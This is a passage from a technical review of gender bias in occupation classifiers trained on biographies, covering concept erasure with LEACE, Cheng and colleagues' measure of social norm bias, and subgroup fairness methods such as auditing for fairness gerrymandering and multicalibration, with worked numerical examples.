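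A simplified case shows why. Take 100 nurses, of whom 80 are women, and 100 surgeons, of whom 20 are women. For some linear score, let surgeons outscore nurses of the same gender by $d$ on average, and let women outscore men in the same occupation by $k$. Only 20% of the women are surgeons, compared with 80% of the men, so the women's overall average minus the men's is

$$(k + 0.2d) - 0.8d = k - 0.6d$$

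LEACE makes the overall difference between women's and men's average scores zero, so $k = 0.6d$. If the score still distinguishes surgeons from nurses, $d$ is not zero, so $k$, the difference between women and men within each occupation, is not zero either. Demographic parity and equalised odds conflict for much the same reason.

He and colleagues tested LEACE on image representations from four models, using 85 pairs of attributes from a collection of celebrity photographs. In all four models, the attribute that LEACE was supposed to erase was still detectable among images with the same task label. The more strongly the two attributes were associated, the more the results of a test that ignored the task label differed from those of a test that accounted for it. The same thing happened with chest X-rays, where the task was to diagnose a collapsed lung and the attribute to hide was whether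 the patient had a chest tube. A modified version of LEACE, which equalises the averages separately for each task label, recovered most of the accuracy that LEACE had lost on the X-rays. The experiments did not involve text, but the proof applies to any numerical representation, including one of biographies.

Preventing non-linear prediction is harder still. *Shielded Representations* (2023) attempts it by training a non-linear classifier to predict the gender label, then shifting each representation in the direction that increases the classifier's error. This stops the classifier used in training from predicting gender, but a different one may still succeed. *LEACE* conjectures that no method can stop every non-linear predictor without damaging the representation, unless somebody knows in detail how the data arose.

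That is a serious limitation for language models, which process text non-linearly at every layer. *LEACE* applies erasure to each layer in turn and tests this on models with up to 30 billion parameters, but it erases information about parts of speech, not gender. The models became much worse at predicting text, whereas erasing random directions made little difference, so the erasure removed something they relied on.

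Developers can also "steer" a generative model by changing its internal numbers while it runs. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that steering a model away from a concept is a special case of LEACE, provided that the numbers have an average of zero and vary equally and independently in every direction. Under those conditions, steering a model away from gender gives only LEACE's guarantee that a linear predictor cannot recover the label at the layer where the developer intervenes, though later layers may still recover it.

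## Measuring whether a classifier rewards conformity to gender norms

Interventions based on "she" and "he" labels can leave the ranking of women within an occupation unchanged. Testing whether that ranking favours masculine writing requires an estimate of how feminine each biography sounds, which Cheng and colleagues got by training a second classifier. They found that women with masculine-sounding biographies tended to get higher scores in male-dominated occupations, and that this pattern persisted to some degree under every intervention they tested. It is much less clear how large the effect is and how much of it is about gender.

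### Counting gendered words

The simplest way to measure gender in a text is to count words from a list. In *Gender Bias in the Job Market*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2017) did this for 17,376,448 English job advertisements published on LinkedIn between 2005 and 2016. They gave each advertisement two scores. For the first, they took the difference between the counts of feminine and masculine words and converted it into a number between −1 (aimed at men) and 1 (aimed at women). For the second, they gave every word a weight, so that "guy" counts for more than "ambitious", and added up the weights.

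Tang and colleagues took their word lists from Textio and Unitive, two companies whose software checked job advertisements for gendered wording. They submitted the 50,000 most frequent words in the advertisements and noted which ones the software flagged. Textio flagged 296 words and Unitive 843, but only 102 words were on both lists. Even so, the yearly averages of the two scores moved together, with a correlation above 0.97. Although the lists showed the same broad trend, the ranking of two surgeons could easily depend on which list is used.

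Measuring gender with word lists also mixes it up with the content of the job. A hospital can hardly advertise for a surgeon without using the word "patient", which was among the most common feminine words in the advertisements, along with "health" and "care". The most common masculine words included "tool" and "driver".

Later researchers turned to models that learn from labelled examples. *Detecting Gender Stereotypes* (Cryan, Tang and colleagues, 2020) compared such a model with word lists rated by crowdworkers. Cheng and colleagues also chose a learned model, partly because human-rated lists cover only a few hundred words, while the biographies contain tens of thousands. It is also unclear how to combine ratings of single words into a rating for a whole text.

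### The norm scorer

The norm scorer is a logistic regression trained to tell "she" biographies from "he" biographies. Its input is the average embedding of the words in a biography, excluding pronouns and titles, and its output is the estimated probability that the biography is labelled "she". Cheng and colleagues treat a high probability as conformity to feminine norms and a low one as conformity to masculine norms.

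A scorer could predict gender fairly well just by recognising occupations, since most nurses are women and most surgeons are men. *Advancing Fairness in Natural Language Processing* (2024) reports that a model given only a person's occupation can predict the gender label in this dataset with 62% accuracy. To prevent this, Cheng and colleagues weighted women and men equally within each occupation when they trained the scorer. It reached 68% accuracy.

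Low accuracy would be a flaw in a gender detector, but this scorer has a different purpose. A woman whose writing it classifies as a man's may be just the sort of person the study is about. Low accuracy is hard to interpret, though. It could mean that women and men in the same job write much alike, or that the scorer misses differences a human reader would notice. If it misses many, its scores are partly noise, and correlations based on them will usually be too close to zero.

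"Norm" also overstates what the scorer learns, which is only which words go with "she" in these biographies. Cheng and colleagues give the example of women's colleges, which women are not stereotyped as attending, though naming one in a biography is a strong sign that the pronoun will be "she". In the 2023 journal version of their paper, they refer more cautiously to "inferred" gender norms.

To check the scorer against human judgement, they used 600 words that American undergraduates had rated from 1 (most feminine) to 5 (most masculine) for a study published in 2004. They measured how strongly the scorer associates each word with a gender by comparing the word's embedding with the scorer's coefficients. The rank correlation with the human ratings was 0.68, so the scorer did learn something that people would recognise as gender. However, the rated words include "wife", "husband", "princess"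 and "prince", which any model of gender ought to get right. The check also involved no ratings of whole biographies, so it is weaker evidence that the scorer can put two surgeons' professional profiles in the right order.

### A correlation among women in one occupation

For each occupation $c$, Cheng and colleagues took the women whose actual occupation is $c$ and computed Spearman's rank correlation, $r_c$, between the norm scorer's outputs for them and the occupation classifier's scores for $c$. A negative $r_c$ means that women with more masculine-coded biographies tend to get higher scores for their own occupation, and a positive one means the opposite.

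Take the five surgeons whose scores fell from 0.9 to 0.3 as their biographies became more feminine-coded. The norm scores below are invented.

| Surgeon | Norm score | Rank | Surgeon score | Rank | Difference in ranks, squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 1 | 0.90 | 5 | 16 |
| B | 0.35 | 2 | 0.70 | 4 | 4 |
| C | 0.50 | 3 | 0.55 | 3 | 0 |
| D | 0.65 | 4 | 0.40 | 2 | 4 |
| E | 0.80 | 5 | 0.30 | 1 | 16 |

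With $n$ people, no ties, and $d_i$ for the difference between person $i$'s two ranks, the formula is

$$r_c = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 40}{5 \times 24} = -1$$

This is the lowest possible value. If B and C swapped surgeon scores, the squared differences would add up to 38 and $r_c$ would be −0.9.

$r_c$ depends only on the order of the scores, so the correlation can be strong even when the scores barely differ. If the five women had surgeon scores of 0.52, 0.51, 0.50, 0.49 and 0.48, $r_c$ would still be −1.

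Cheng and colleagues plot $r_c$ for every occupation but print exact values only for professors. Among 10,677 women, $r_c$ was between 0.09 and 0.11 with the bag of words, a slight preference for feminine-coded biographies. It was −0.01 or −0.02 with word embeddings, which is practically zero. They mark all these values as significant at the 1% level. That is hard to understand for −0.01, because the standard error of a correlation among 10,677 people is about 0.01.

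### The pattern across 28 occupations

To summarise all the occupations in one number, Cheng and colleagues computed a second rank correlation, between $r_c$ and the share of women in each occupation. They write it as $\rho(\mathbf{p}_C, \mathbf{r}_C)$; we can call it the "norm correlation". A high positive value means that the more women an occupation has, the more its classifier favours feminine writing among women, and the more men it has, the more its classifier favours masculine writing.

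With no intervention, the norm correlation was 0.85 for word embeddings, 0.80 for the bag of words and 0.46 for BERT. De-Arteaga and colleagues had found a similar pattern between women and men: the gap in true positive rates correlated with the share of women. The two patterns may well have the same cause. A negative weight on "mother" in a surgeon classifier would lower women's average score relative to men's, and would also lower the scores of women who use the word relative to those of other women.

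The norm correlation ignores the general level of $r_c$, so it is easy to misread. If a classifier's $r_c$ rises steadily from 0.1 in the occupation with the fewest women to 0.5 in the one with the most, its norm correlation is 1, but it favours feminine writing in every occupation. Another classifier might have an $r_c$ of around −0.4 in every occupation, with small variations unrelated to the share of women. It would penalise feminine writing everywhere and still have a norm correlation of about 0. Cheng and colleagues report that their classifiers did favour masculine writing in male-dominated occupations, which rules out the first case for them, but the norm correlation alone could not have shown this.

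### What the interventions changed

For differences between women and men, Cheng and colleagues used the root-mean-square gap in true positive rates:

$$\text{Gap} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{28}\sum_{c}\bigl(\mathrm{TPR}_{c,\text{she}} - \mathrm{TPR}_{c,\text{he}}\bigr)^2}$$

Squaring the gaps stops those in opposite directions from cancelling out and gives large gaps more weight. For two occupations with gaps of 0.30 and −0.10, the plain average is 0.10 and the root-mean-square is 0.22.

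The table gives their results. In the last column, the norm scorer uses only words that they classed as irrelevant to the occupation.

| Text representation and intervention | Accuracy | Gap | Norm correlation | Norm correlation, irrelevant words only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words, reweighting | 0.92 | 0.078 | 0.79 | 0.44 |
| Bag of words, thresholds | 0.95 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| Bag of words, separate classifiers | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.78 | 0.26 |
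| Bag of words, name penalty | 0.95 | 0.074 | 0.74 | 0.46 |
| Word embeddings, reweighting | 0.94 | 0.061 | 0.77 | 0.32 |
| Word embeddings, thresholds | 0.97 | 0 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| Word embeddings, separate classifiers | 0.94 | 0.060 | 0.82 | 0.43 |
| Word embeddings, reductions | 0.88 | 0.035 | 0.59 | 0.06 |
| BERT, reweighting | 0.84 | 0.11 | 0.46 | 0.08 |
| BERT, thresholds | 0.85 | 0 | 0.46 | −0.04 |
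| BERT, separate classifiers | 0.85 | 0.22 | 0.48 | −0.05 |

The classifier using word embeddings with thresholds has zero gap between women and men, but its norm correlation is 0.85, the highest in the table. A company that looked only at the gap would think this classifier was the fairest.

Cheng and colleagues conclude that thresholds leave the strongest association with gender norms. This is true for word embeddings. It is also true for the bag of words, but by only 0.01. It is false for BERT, where separate classifiers leave a slightly stronger association and reweighting ties with thresholds. Differences this small mean very little with only 28 occupations, because the 95% confidence interval around a correlation of 0.80 would run from about 0.6 to 0.9.

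Only the reductions method, which changes how much each mistake counts during training, made a large difference. It brought the norm correlation for word embeddings down to 0.59 and the gap to 0.035, but accuracy fell to 0.88. For the bag of words and word embeddings, accuracy is the average over 28 separate yes-or-no questions, and each person has exactly one occupation, so a program that always answered "no" would be right 27 times out of 28, or 96.4% of the time. The reductions classifier is well below that, so its scores may be noisier than the others, and noisy scores correlate less with everything, including gender norms. BERT's accuracy is not comparable because BERT had to choose one occupation out of 28.

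BERT's lower norm correlations might mean that better language models rely less on gender norms, but they might also result from how the norm scorer was built. The scorer uses the same averaged word embeddings as the word-embedding classifiers, so the two are likely to respond to a text in similar ways even where gender is irrelevant. BERT represents text differently and shares fewer of these responses with the scorer. Repeating the analysis with a norm scorer built on BERT would help to distinguish between the two explanations.

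### Thresholds cannot change the measure

Thresholds preserve the order of scores within each group, so the finding that they have no effect on social norm bias follows from the definition of $r_c$ and would hold in any experiment.

Decisions do change with the threshold, however, and candidates care about the decision. In the five-surgeon example, a threshold of 0.6 accepts only A and B, but a threshold of 0.25 accepts all five. At 0.25, anyone searching for surgeons sees the women treated identically, although $r_c$ is still −1. A strongly negative $r_c$ therefore means that decisions could favour masculine writing, and how much they do depends on the threshold. In a ranked list of candidates, the order determines who gets noticed, so $r_c$ is more relevant.

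In *Algorithms That Adjust for Worker Race, Gender Still Show Biases*, UT Austin's statement about the study, De-Arteaga says that the minority members who benefit from an intervention will be those who conform most to the majority's norms. When the intervention is a lower threshold, this is exactly true if $r_c$ is −1, as it is for the five surgeons. If the correlation is weaker, it is only a tendency, with many exceptions.

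Preserving the order within a group can also be desirable. Baumann defines "within-group fairness" as requiring that everyone a decision rule accepts have a higher probability of a positive outcome than anyone it rejects from the same group. Ordinary thresholds satisfy this if the scores are good estimates of that probability. Accepting D ahead of B would be unreasonable if D scores lower because her biography contains less evidence that she is a surgeon. But if she scores lower because she mentions her children, the order needs correcting, even though $r_c$ has the same value in both cases.

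### How large is the effect?

The norm correlation has the same weakness as $r_c$, because it too uses only ranks. Suppose three occupations have 10%, 50% and 90% women. One classifier has $r_c$ values of −0.4, 0 and 0.4, and another has −0.04, 0 and 0.04. Both have a norm correlation of 1, although the second classifier's predictions barely vary with how women write.

The workshop version of the paper, *Are You Man Enough?* (2021), avoided this by using covariance, on the grounds that correlation misses the range of the values. The later version nevertheless dropped covariance. For each occupation, the difference between its share of women and the average share is multiplied by the difference between its $r_c$ and the average $r_c$, and the covariance is the average of these products. In the example, it is 0.107 for the first classifier and 0.0107 for the second.

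The choice affects which interventions look effective.

| Text representation and intervention | Covariance (workshop version) | Norm correlation (later version) |
|---|---|---|
| Bag of words, thresholds | 0.023 | 0.80 |
| Bag of words, separate classifiers | 0.014 | 0.78 |
| Bag of words, name penalty | 0.021 | 0.74 |
| Word embeddings, thresholds | 0.046 | 0.85 |
| Word embeddings, separate classifiers | 0.040 | 0.82 |
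| Word embeddings, reductions | 0.022 | 0.59 |
| BERT, thresholds | 0.021 | 0.46 |
| BERT, separate classifiers | 0.021 | 0.48 |

Training separate bag-of-words classifiers barely reduced the norm correlation, and the name penalty reduced it slightly more. The covariance fell by about 40% with separate classifiers but by less than 10% with the name penalty. The workshop version also used ordinary correlations for $r_c$ instead of rank correlations, so the columns differ in more than one way. Covariance seems the better guide for choosing between interventions, although it also ignores the general level of $r_c$.

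The covariances allow a rough estimate of how strong the preference for masculine writing is among surgeons. Dividing the covariance by the variance of the shares of women gives the slope of the best-fitting line. If the shares have a standard deviation of about 0.25, which is plausible for a list that includes surgeons (14.6% women) and nurses (about 91%), the slope for word embeddings without a change in training is

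$$\frac{0.046}{0.25^2} \approx 0.74$$

The line then rises by about 0.56 between surgeons and nurses. If it crosses zero around the middle, $r_c$ is about −0.28 for surgeons. Assuming roughly bell-shaped scores, the more masculine-coded of two randomly chosen female surgeons' biographies would get the higher surgeon score about 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The same reasoning gives about 54% for the bag of words.

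These figures assume a particular spread and a linear relationship, so they could easily be off by several points. The effect appears real but modest for any one woman, and much smaller than a norm correlation of 0.85 might suggest. If the norm scorer is noisy, the true effect is larger. A recruiter who used the classifier on thousands of people would still pass on a consistent bias.

### Gendered words that belong to the job

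A classifier can use gendered words for good reasons. Cheng and colleagues give the example of "computer", which the norm scorer rates as slightly masculine. A classifier should be allowed to use it to identify software engineers. If most of the association came from words like this, there would be little reason to object. UT Austin's statement describes a less obvious case, in which the classifier was less likely to identify female surgeons as surgeons if they wrote "empowerment". It may have penalised a feminine-sounding word, or it may have reasonably learned that life coaches and yoga teachers use the word more than surgeons do.

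Balancing women and men within each occupation does not fully solve this problem, because women and men in the same occupation may do different work. Cheng and colleagues therefore trained another norm scorer for each occupation, using only words they classed as irrelevant to it. They counted a word as relevant to surgery if female surgeons used it at a significantly different rate from women in general, and male surgeons used it at a significantly different rate from men in general. They checked for these differences with a chi-squared test at the 99% level, and classed about 40% of the words as irrelevant.

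The norm correlation fell in every row of the main table. For word embeddings with thresholds, it fell from 0.85 to 0.60, which is still substantial. With 28 occupations, a correlation has to be about 0.37 to differ from zero at the 5% level. Five of the eleven results reach that value, none of them from BERT. Cheng and colleagues say that the trends are the same as before and that thresholds again have the highest values for every text representation. Their BERT figures, 0.08 for reweighting and −0.04 for thresholds, fit neither statement.

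The results may have fallen because job-related words inflated the original ones, or because the restricted scorers are worse. The restricted scorers' average accuracy was 61%, and their correlation with the human ratings of words was 0.58. Noise alone should shrink all the results by a similar proportion, but the thresholds result fell by less than a third for word embeddings and disappeared for BERT. This suggests that job-related words explain at least part of the fall for BERT. But with only 28 occupations, a measured value of −0.04 is compatible with a true value of 0.3.

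The test for relevance also removes some words that critics would want to keep. If surgeons of both genders mention being parents less often than other people do, "mother" and "father" may count as relevant to surgery. Cheng and colleagues accept that their rule is cautious and removes words with no apparent connection to the job. The remaining words are mostly ones that one gender uses more than the other whatever the job. Reweighting should make such words useless for predicting the job. The results for word embeddings fit this expectation, with a figure of 0.32 for reweighting and 0.60 for thresholds. The results for the bag of words fit less well, at 0.44 and 0.52.

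### One scale learned from two labels

The norm scorer gives graded scores, but it learned its scale from the labels "she" and "he". Biographies that use other pronouns did not contribute to the scale. Because the scale has only one dimension, masculine and feminine content in the same biography cancel out.

Cheng and colleagues applied this measure to the 21 professors whose biographies used non-binary pronouns. The correlation between the norm score and the professor score was between 0.32 and 0.36 with the bag of words, and between 0.29 and 0.31 with word embeddings. At face value, these correlations suggest that the classifiers favoured feminine-coded writing more in this group than among women. With 21 people, though, a correlation has to reach about 0.43 to be significant at the 5% level. The 95% confidence interval around 0.36 runs from roughly −0.1 to 0.7, so the result is compatible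 with both no preference and a very strong one. Even a much larger sample would not show whether these biographies conform to any norm for non-binary people, because a scorer trained to separate women from men can only estimate how much they resemble women's biographies.

Cheng and colleagues computed $r_c$ only for women, although they could have computed it for men too. They therefore did not test whether a male nurse with a masculine-coded biography gets a lower nurse score than his male colleagues. They also acknowledge that the biographies are all in English, that the norms are those of one collection of web pages, and that the study does not consider how gender interacts with race or class.

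### Replications and successors

No direct replication seems to have appeared by late 2026, so the main results rest on one dataset and on models that are now old. The most advanced of them, BERT, dates from 2018. The journal version has eight citations in Scopus, a database of academic publications. In an interview with Blumberg in *Algorithms for Hiring*, De-Arteaga says that the measure extends naturally to tasks other than occupation classification, but that more work is needed on how common the bias is elsewhere and what effects it has.

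Newer studies that use the same biographies have mostly gone back to comparing women with men. *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* tested several ways of reducing bias in Llama-3.1 and judged them by the gap in true positive rates. Self-debiasing lowered the root-mean-square gap from 28.5 to 25.9 percentage points, and a method called DDP raised it to 30.4. Neither figure shows which women gained or lost.

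*Fine-Tuning Strategy, Not Just Data* (2026) audits embedding models, which turn whole texts into lists of numbers, for use in recruitment. Using 99,000 of the biographies, it calculates the average similarity between women's and men's biographies in each occupation, and treats higher similarity as less bias. This measure discards the variation that Cheng and colleagues were interested in. It can also count variety as bias. If poets write very different biographies from one another, whatever their gender, the average similarity between women's and men's biographies will be low, but so will the average similarity among women's biographies. Comparing the two averages would reveal this.

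The closest recent work, *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), varied the wording of job postings rather than candidates' texts. Six language models acted as recruiters and rated candidates from 1 to 10. Female candidates got lower ratings when the posting used "agentic" words, which stress assertiveness and independence, than when it used "communal" words, which stress warmth and cooperation. After adjusting for how high each model's ratings tended to be, the effect size for women was 0.448, meaning that a rating under a communal posting beat one under an agentic posting about 72% of the time, counting ties as half. For men, the effect was 0.156 and not statistically significant. Gendered wording can therefore influence newer models' ratings, but the experiment does not test for social norm bias among women because the candidates differed by gender label,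 not by how feminine their own texts were.

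## Fairness measures for smaller groups and for degrees of gender

Cheng and colleagues designed the norm correlation for one kind of bias. Other researchers have extended demographic parity and equalised odds themselves to cover more than two groups, large collections of overlapping subgroups, or attributes measured by degree. Adding groups addresses the complaint that "she" and "he" are too few categories. Overlapping subgroups represent differences among women, though still as categories. Graded attributes address the complaint that gender in a text is a matter of degree, and using several at once avoids a single scale from masculine to feminine. None of these extensions settles whether gender belongs to the person or to the text, because that depends on what the researcher measures.

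### More categories

With three or more groups there is no longer one difference to report. A measure that Jiang, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Generalized Demographic Parity for Group Fairness*, describe adds up each group's distance from the overall rate:

$$\sum_{s} \bigl|P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=s) - P(\hat{Y}=1)\bigr|$$

*Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* covers several attributes at once by treating each combination, such as black women, as a separate group. It also criticises the common shortcut of comparing one category with all the others pooled. Suppose a classifier correctly identifies 80% of 1,000 female surgeons, 80% of 1,000 male surgeons and 40% of 20 surgeons whose biographies use "they". Comparing women with everybody else gives 80% against 79.2%, which almost completely hides the third group's low rate.

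The two criteria also conflict less when there are more categories of outcome. For yes-or-no decisions, demographic parity and equalised odds can both hold only if the base rates are equal or the classifier is useless. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics* shows that with three or more classes, both can hold under very specific conditions. For example, a dataset might contain 50 poets, 40 nurses and 10 surgeons per 100 women, and 50 poets, 10 nurses and 40 surgeons per 100 men. A classifier that recognises every poet and tosses a coin between "nurse" and "surgeon" for everyone else satisfies both criteria. However, it cannot tell nurses from surgeons, which is the only distinction on which the women and men in this dataset differ.

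Small groups remain the main practical problem. *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2025) analyses how far a classifier's demographic parity on its training data can differ from its demographic parity on new people. The limit that the paper proves includes the term

$$\frac{1}{n_0+2} + \frac{1}{n_1+2}$$

where $n_0$ and $n_1$ are the sizes of the two groups. For the 10,677 professors with "she" and the 21 with non-binary pronouns in Cheng and colleagues' data, the term is 0.0436, and the 21 account for 0.0435 of it. Ten thousand more women's biographies would hardly change it, while 21 more non-binary ones would nearly halve it.

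### Fairness gerrymandering

Checking fairness one attribute at a time can hide extreme unfairness to people with a particular combination of attributes. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) describes a hypothetical population with equal numbers of black men, black women, white men and white women, and a classifier that accepts exactly the black men and the white women. The classifier accepts half of each gender and half of each race, so demographic parity holds for both attributes, even though it rejects every black woman.

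Kearns and colleagues also found similar violations when they applied standard learning methods to real data. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) cites experiments from 2019 in which reweighting, adversarial training and adjustments after training often satisfied the fairness criteria for single attributes but left substantial violations for combinations of attributes.

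Kearns and colleagues propose checking a very large collection of subgroups. Each subgroup is a rule $g$ that takes a person's protected attributes $x$ and returns 1 for members and 0 for everyone else. For demographic parity, every rule in the collection must satisfy

$$P(g(x)=1) \times \bigl|P(\hat{Y}=1) - P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid g(x)=1)\bigr| \le \gamma$$

so the subgroup's size multiplied by its distance from the overall rate must not exceed a tolerance $\gamma$. In the earlier example with 200 women and 200 men, the women with feminine-coded biographies are a quarter of the population. The classifier accepts 34% of them and 45% of people overall, so the product is $0.25 \times 0.11 = 0.0275$. An auditor with a tolerance of 0.02 would object, and one with a tolerance of 0.03 would not.

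Multiplying by size keeps tiny subgroups, whose rates are mostly noise, from dominating the audit. But it also means that a subgroup smaller than $\gamma$ can never violate the criterion, even if the classifier rejects all of its members. A tolerance of $\gamma = 0.01$ leaves any group that makes up less than 1% of the population unprotected, probably including people whose biographies use "they".

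### How an audit works and what it costs

The collection cannot include every possible subgroup, because any classifier that makes mistakes is unfair to the people it misclassifies. Kearns and colleagues limit it to rules of a simple form. One option is combinations of attribute values; another is linear threshold rules, which add up weighted attributes and compare the sum with a cut-off. Even so, there are too many rules to test one by one, so the audit turns the search into a prediction problem:

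1. Record each person's protected attributes and the classifier's decision, and hide everything else.
2. Train a rule of the chosen form to predict the decision from the protected attributes.
3. If it predicts better than chance, take the people for whom it predicts "yes", or those for whom it predicts "no", and measure their acceptance rate.

If protected attributes help to predict the decisions, some subgroup must have an unusual rate. Kearns and colleagues prove this for classifiers that accept half of the population. If the product for some subgroup is $\gamma$, a rule of the chosen form predicts the decisions with accuracy of at least $\tfrac12 + \gamma$. Conversely, a rule with that accuracy identifies a subgroup with a product of at least $\gamma/2$. In the gerrymandering example, black women have a product of $0.25 \times 0.5 = 0.125$, and the rule "no for black women, yes for everyone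 else" correctly predicts 75% of the decisions. To compare false positive rates, the auditor runs the same procedure only on people whose true outcome is negative.

However, the best rule is hard to find. Kearns and colleagues prove that auditing is equivalent to weak agnostic learning, in which an algorithm must do better than chance on data that no available rule fits perfectly. Under standard assumptions, no algorithm can always solve this problem in a reasonable time, even for simple combinations of attributes. Ordinary methods such as logistic regression often work well anyway, but they can miss a violation. An audit that relies on them can therefore provide solid evidence of a disparity but only weaker evidence of fairness.

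The same search can guide training. In each round, one algorithm looks for the subgroup with the worst violation, and another trains a classifier with a higher penalty for the mistakes that caused it. Kearns and colleagues ran this procedure on a dataset about crime in American communities, with 18 protected attributes and linear threshold rules. The false positive rates became roughly equal across the subgroups, and the error rates were still lower than a trivial classifier's.

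### Can "women with feminine-coded biographies" be a subgroup?

Fairness measures for smaller groups can cover degrees of gender, but only if somebody declares the femininity of a biography to be a protected attribute. Kearns and colleagues separate protected attributes from all other data, and their auditor may not even know that the other data exist. If the only protected attribute is "she" or "he", no rule for defining groups can distinguish one woman from another.

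Suppose the auditor adds a norm score $f$ between 0 and 1, and records $w = 1$ for women and $w = 0$ for men. The rule

$$2w + f > 2.5$$

then picks out exactly the women with a norm score above 0.5. Changing the 2.5 changes the cut-off, and linear threshold rules include all such variants. The auditor therefore does not have to decide in advance where "feminine-coded" begins, which was one of the objections to adding style labels.

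This approach still requires someone to build the norm scorer. Cheng and colleagues point out that there is no unique scorer, because different models can predict "she" equally well and yet score individual biographies differently. They therefore call their approach a diagnostic framework rather than a single metric. Auditors could instead treat the presence of particular words as protected attributes and let the search combine them, but they would then have to judge which words to include. Including "mother" lets the search find women who mention being mothers, whereas including "paediatric" may lead it to report a specialism as a gender problem.

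### Multicalibration

Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, drop the requirement that subgroups depend on protected attributes. They start from calibration, which requires that about 60% of the people with a surgeon score of 0.6 really are surgeons. A classifier is multicalibrated if this holds, to within a tolerance $\varepsilon$, in every set $S$ of a large collection and at every score $v$ (with an allowance for a small fraction of each set):

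$$\bigl|v - P(Y=1 \mid \text{score}=v,\ \text{person in } S)\bigr| \le \varepsilon$$

The sets can overlap, and the collection can contain every set that a computation below some complexity limit can identify from the data. For biographies, one such set could be the texts that contain "she" and "daughter" but not "award". Nobody has to name the set in advance or decide that it concerns gender.

Ordinary calibration can miss errors within a group. Suppose 100 women have a score of 0.6 and 60 of them are surgeons, so the scores are calibrated for women as a whole. Of the 50 with feminine-coded biographies, 38 are surgeons (76%), compared with 22 of the other 50 (44%). The classifier underrates the first half and overrates the second. The training algorithm searches for a set and a score at which the observed rate differs from the score by more than $\varepsilon$, moves those people's scores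 towards that rate, and searches again. Each correction brings the scores closer to the true probabilities, so the process ends after a limited number of steps.

If the smallest set contains a share $q$ of the population and the collection contains $|C|$ sets, the number of labelled examples that suffices grows in proportion to

$$\frac{\log |C|}{\varepsilon^{5.5}\, q^{1.5}}$$

Squaring the number of sets only doubles the amount of data required, but halving $\varepsilon$ for greater precision multiplies it by about 45. The running time grows in proportion to the number of sets, and for large collections Hébert-Johnson and colleagues face the same hard learning problem as Kearns and colleagues.

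Multicalibration has been proved to raise the average squared error by less than $6\varepsilon$. Giving everybody a score of 0.5 already keeps the squared error from the true probabilities to at most 0.25, so the bound is of little use unless $\varepsilon$ is below about 0.04. A stronger argument for multicalibration is that its corrections fix mistakes, whereas methods that equalise rates may have to introduce them.

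Multicalibration does not equalise true positive rates, and Hébert-Johnson and colleagues defend this with an example about weather forecasts. For each of ten days, a forecaster gives an 80% chance of rain in one city and a 20% chance in another. It rains on eight of the days in the first city and two in the second. The forecasts are as good as anyone could ask for, but the average forecast on rainy days is 80% in the first city and 20% in the second.

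Female surgeons can be scored like those rainy days. If 80% of the women with masculine-coded biographies and 20% of those with feminine-coded ones are surgeons, and the texts contain no other useful information, scores of 0.8 and 0.2 are multicalibrated. But the surgeons with feminine-coded biographies all get the lower score. Multicalibration prevents a classifier from underrating feminine writing relative to the evidence but still lets it treat feminine writing as evidence, so it addresses only part of the complaint about social norm bias. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues also state that it does nothing about unfairness in the data, such as job titles that reflect past discrimination.

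### Measuring parity by degree

A graded attribute can come from people themselves as well as from a text. *fairret* (2023), a framework for adding fairness penalties during training, lets people give a measure of their gender identity by stating how strongly they identify with a group. It also accepts a probability from another classifier, such as a norm score, which measures gendered language.

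Let $R$ be the surgeon score and $G$ the graded attribute. Grari, Charpentier and Detyniecki (2022), in *A Fair Pricing Model via Adversarial Learning*, define demographic parity for this case by requiring the distribution of scores to be the same at every value of $G$:

$$P(R \le r \mid G = g) = P(R \le r) \quad \text{for all } r \text{ and } g$$

Demographic parity requires predictions to be independent of a protected attribute, such as gender or age, while equalised odds requires this only among people with the same true outcome. In the paper's example of car insurance, drivers of every age pay the same average price under demographic parity, while equalised odds lets prices vary with the actual cost of claims.

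An ordinary correlation can miss this kind of dependence. *Fairness-Aware Neural Rényi Minimization for Continuous Features* (2019) gives the example of a number and its square, where the number is drawn evenly from between −1 and 1. The square depends entirely on the number, yet their linear correlation is zero. Rank correlation, which Cheng and colleagues used, detects any steady rise or fall but also misses a pattern that rises and then falls.

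Maximal correlation avoids this by trying out every way of transforming the two variables and keeping the highest correlation:

$$\mathrm{HGR}(R, G) = \max_{f,\,h}\ \mathrm{corr}\bigl(f(R),\, h(G)\bigr)$$

HGR stands for Hirschfeld, Gebelein and Rényi, who developed the measure. *Rényi Fair Inference* (2019) explains that it is zero if and only if the variables are independent, which is what demographic parity requires. It is hard to compute because there are infinitely many transformations to search. For categorical variables, Lee, Bu and colleagues (2020), in *A Maximal Correlation Approach to Imposing Fairness in Machine Learning*, obtain it from a standard matrix calculation. For continuous variables, researchers approximate it, for instance with two neural networks that learn $f$ and $h$.

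Jiang and colleagues wanted something easier to compute. Their generalised demographic parity takes the average score at each value of $G$, measures how far it is from the overall average, and averages these distances:

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}_G\,\bigl|\,\mathbb{E}[R \mid G] - \mathbb{E}[R]\,\bigr|$$

Suppose that femininity is low in a quarter of female surgeons' biographies, medium in half and high in a quarter. The table shows three classifiers. Both correlations are between femininity and the classifier's decisions, assuming that each mean score is the probability of a "yes".

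| Mean score at low, middle and high femininity | Linear correlation | Maximal correlation | Generalised parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 | −0.31 | 0.31 | 0.1 |
| 0.5, 0.9, 0.5 | 0 | 0.44 | 0.2 |
| 0.71, 0.70, 0.69 | −0.02 | 0.02 | 0.005 |

All three classifiers have an overall mean of 0.7. The first has a gap of $0.25 \times 0.2 + 0.5 \times 0 + 0.25 \times 0.2 = 0.1$. The second penalises women whose writing is either unusually feminine or unusually masculine, and its gap is $0.25 \times 0.2 + 0.5 \times 0.2 + 0.25 \times 0.2 = 0.2$. It treats women least equally of the three, but a linear or rank correlation would not detect this.

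When applied to scores instead of decisions, maximal correlation can be high even when the scores barely differ, as can the rank correlation among women. If every woman at a given level gets the mean score for that level, her level determines her score, and the maximal correlation is 1 for all three classifiers. The generalised gap is in the same units as the scores, so its size can be interpreted directly.

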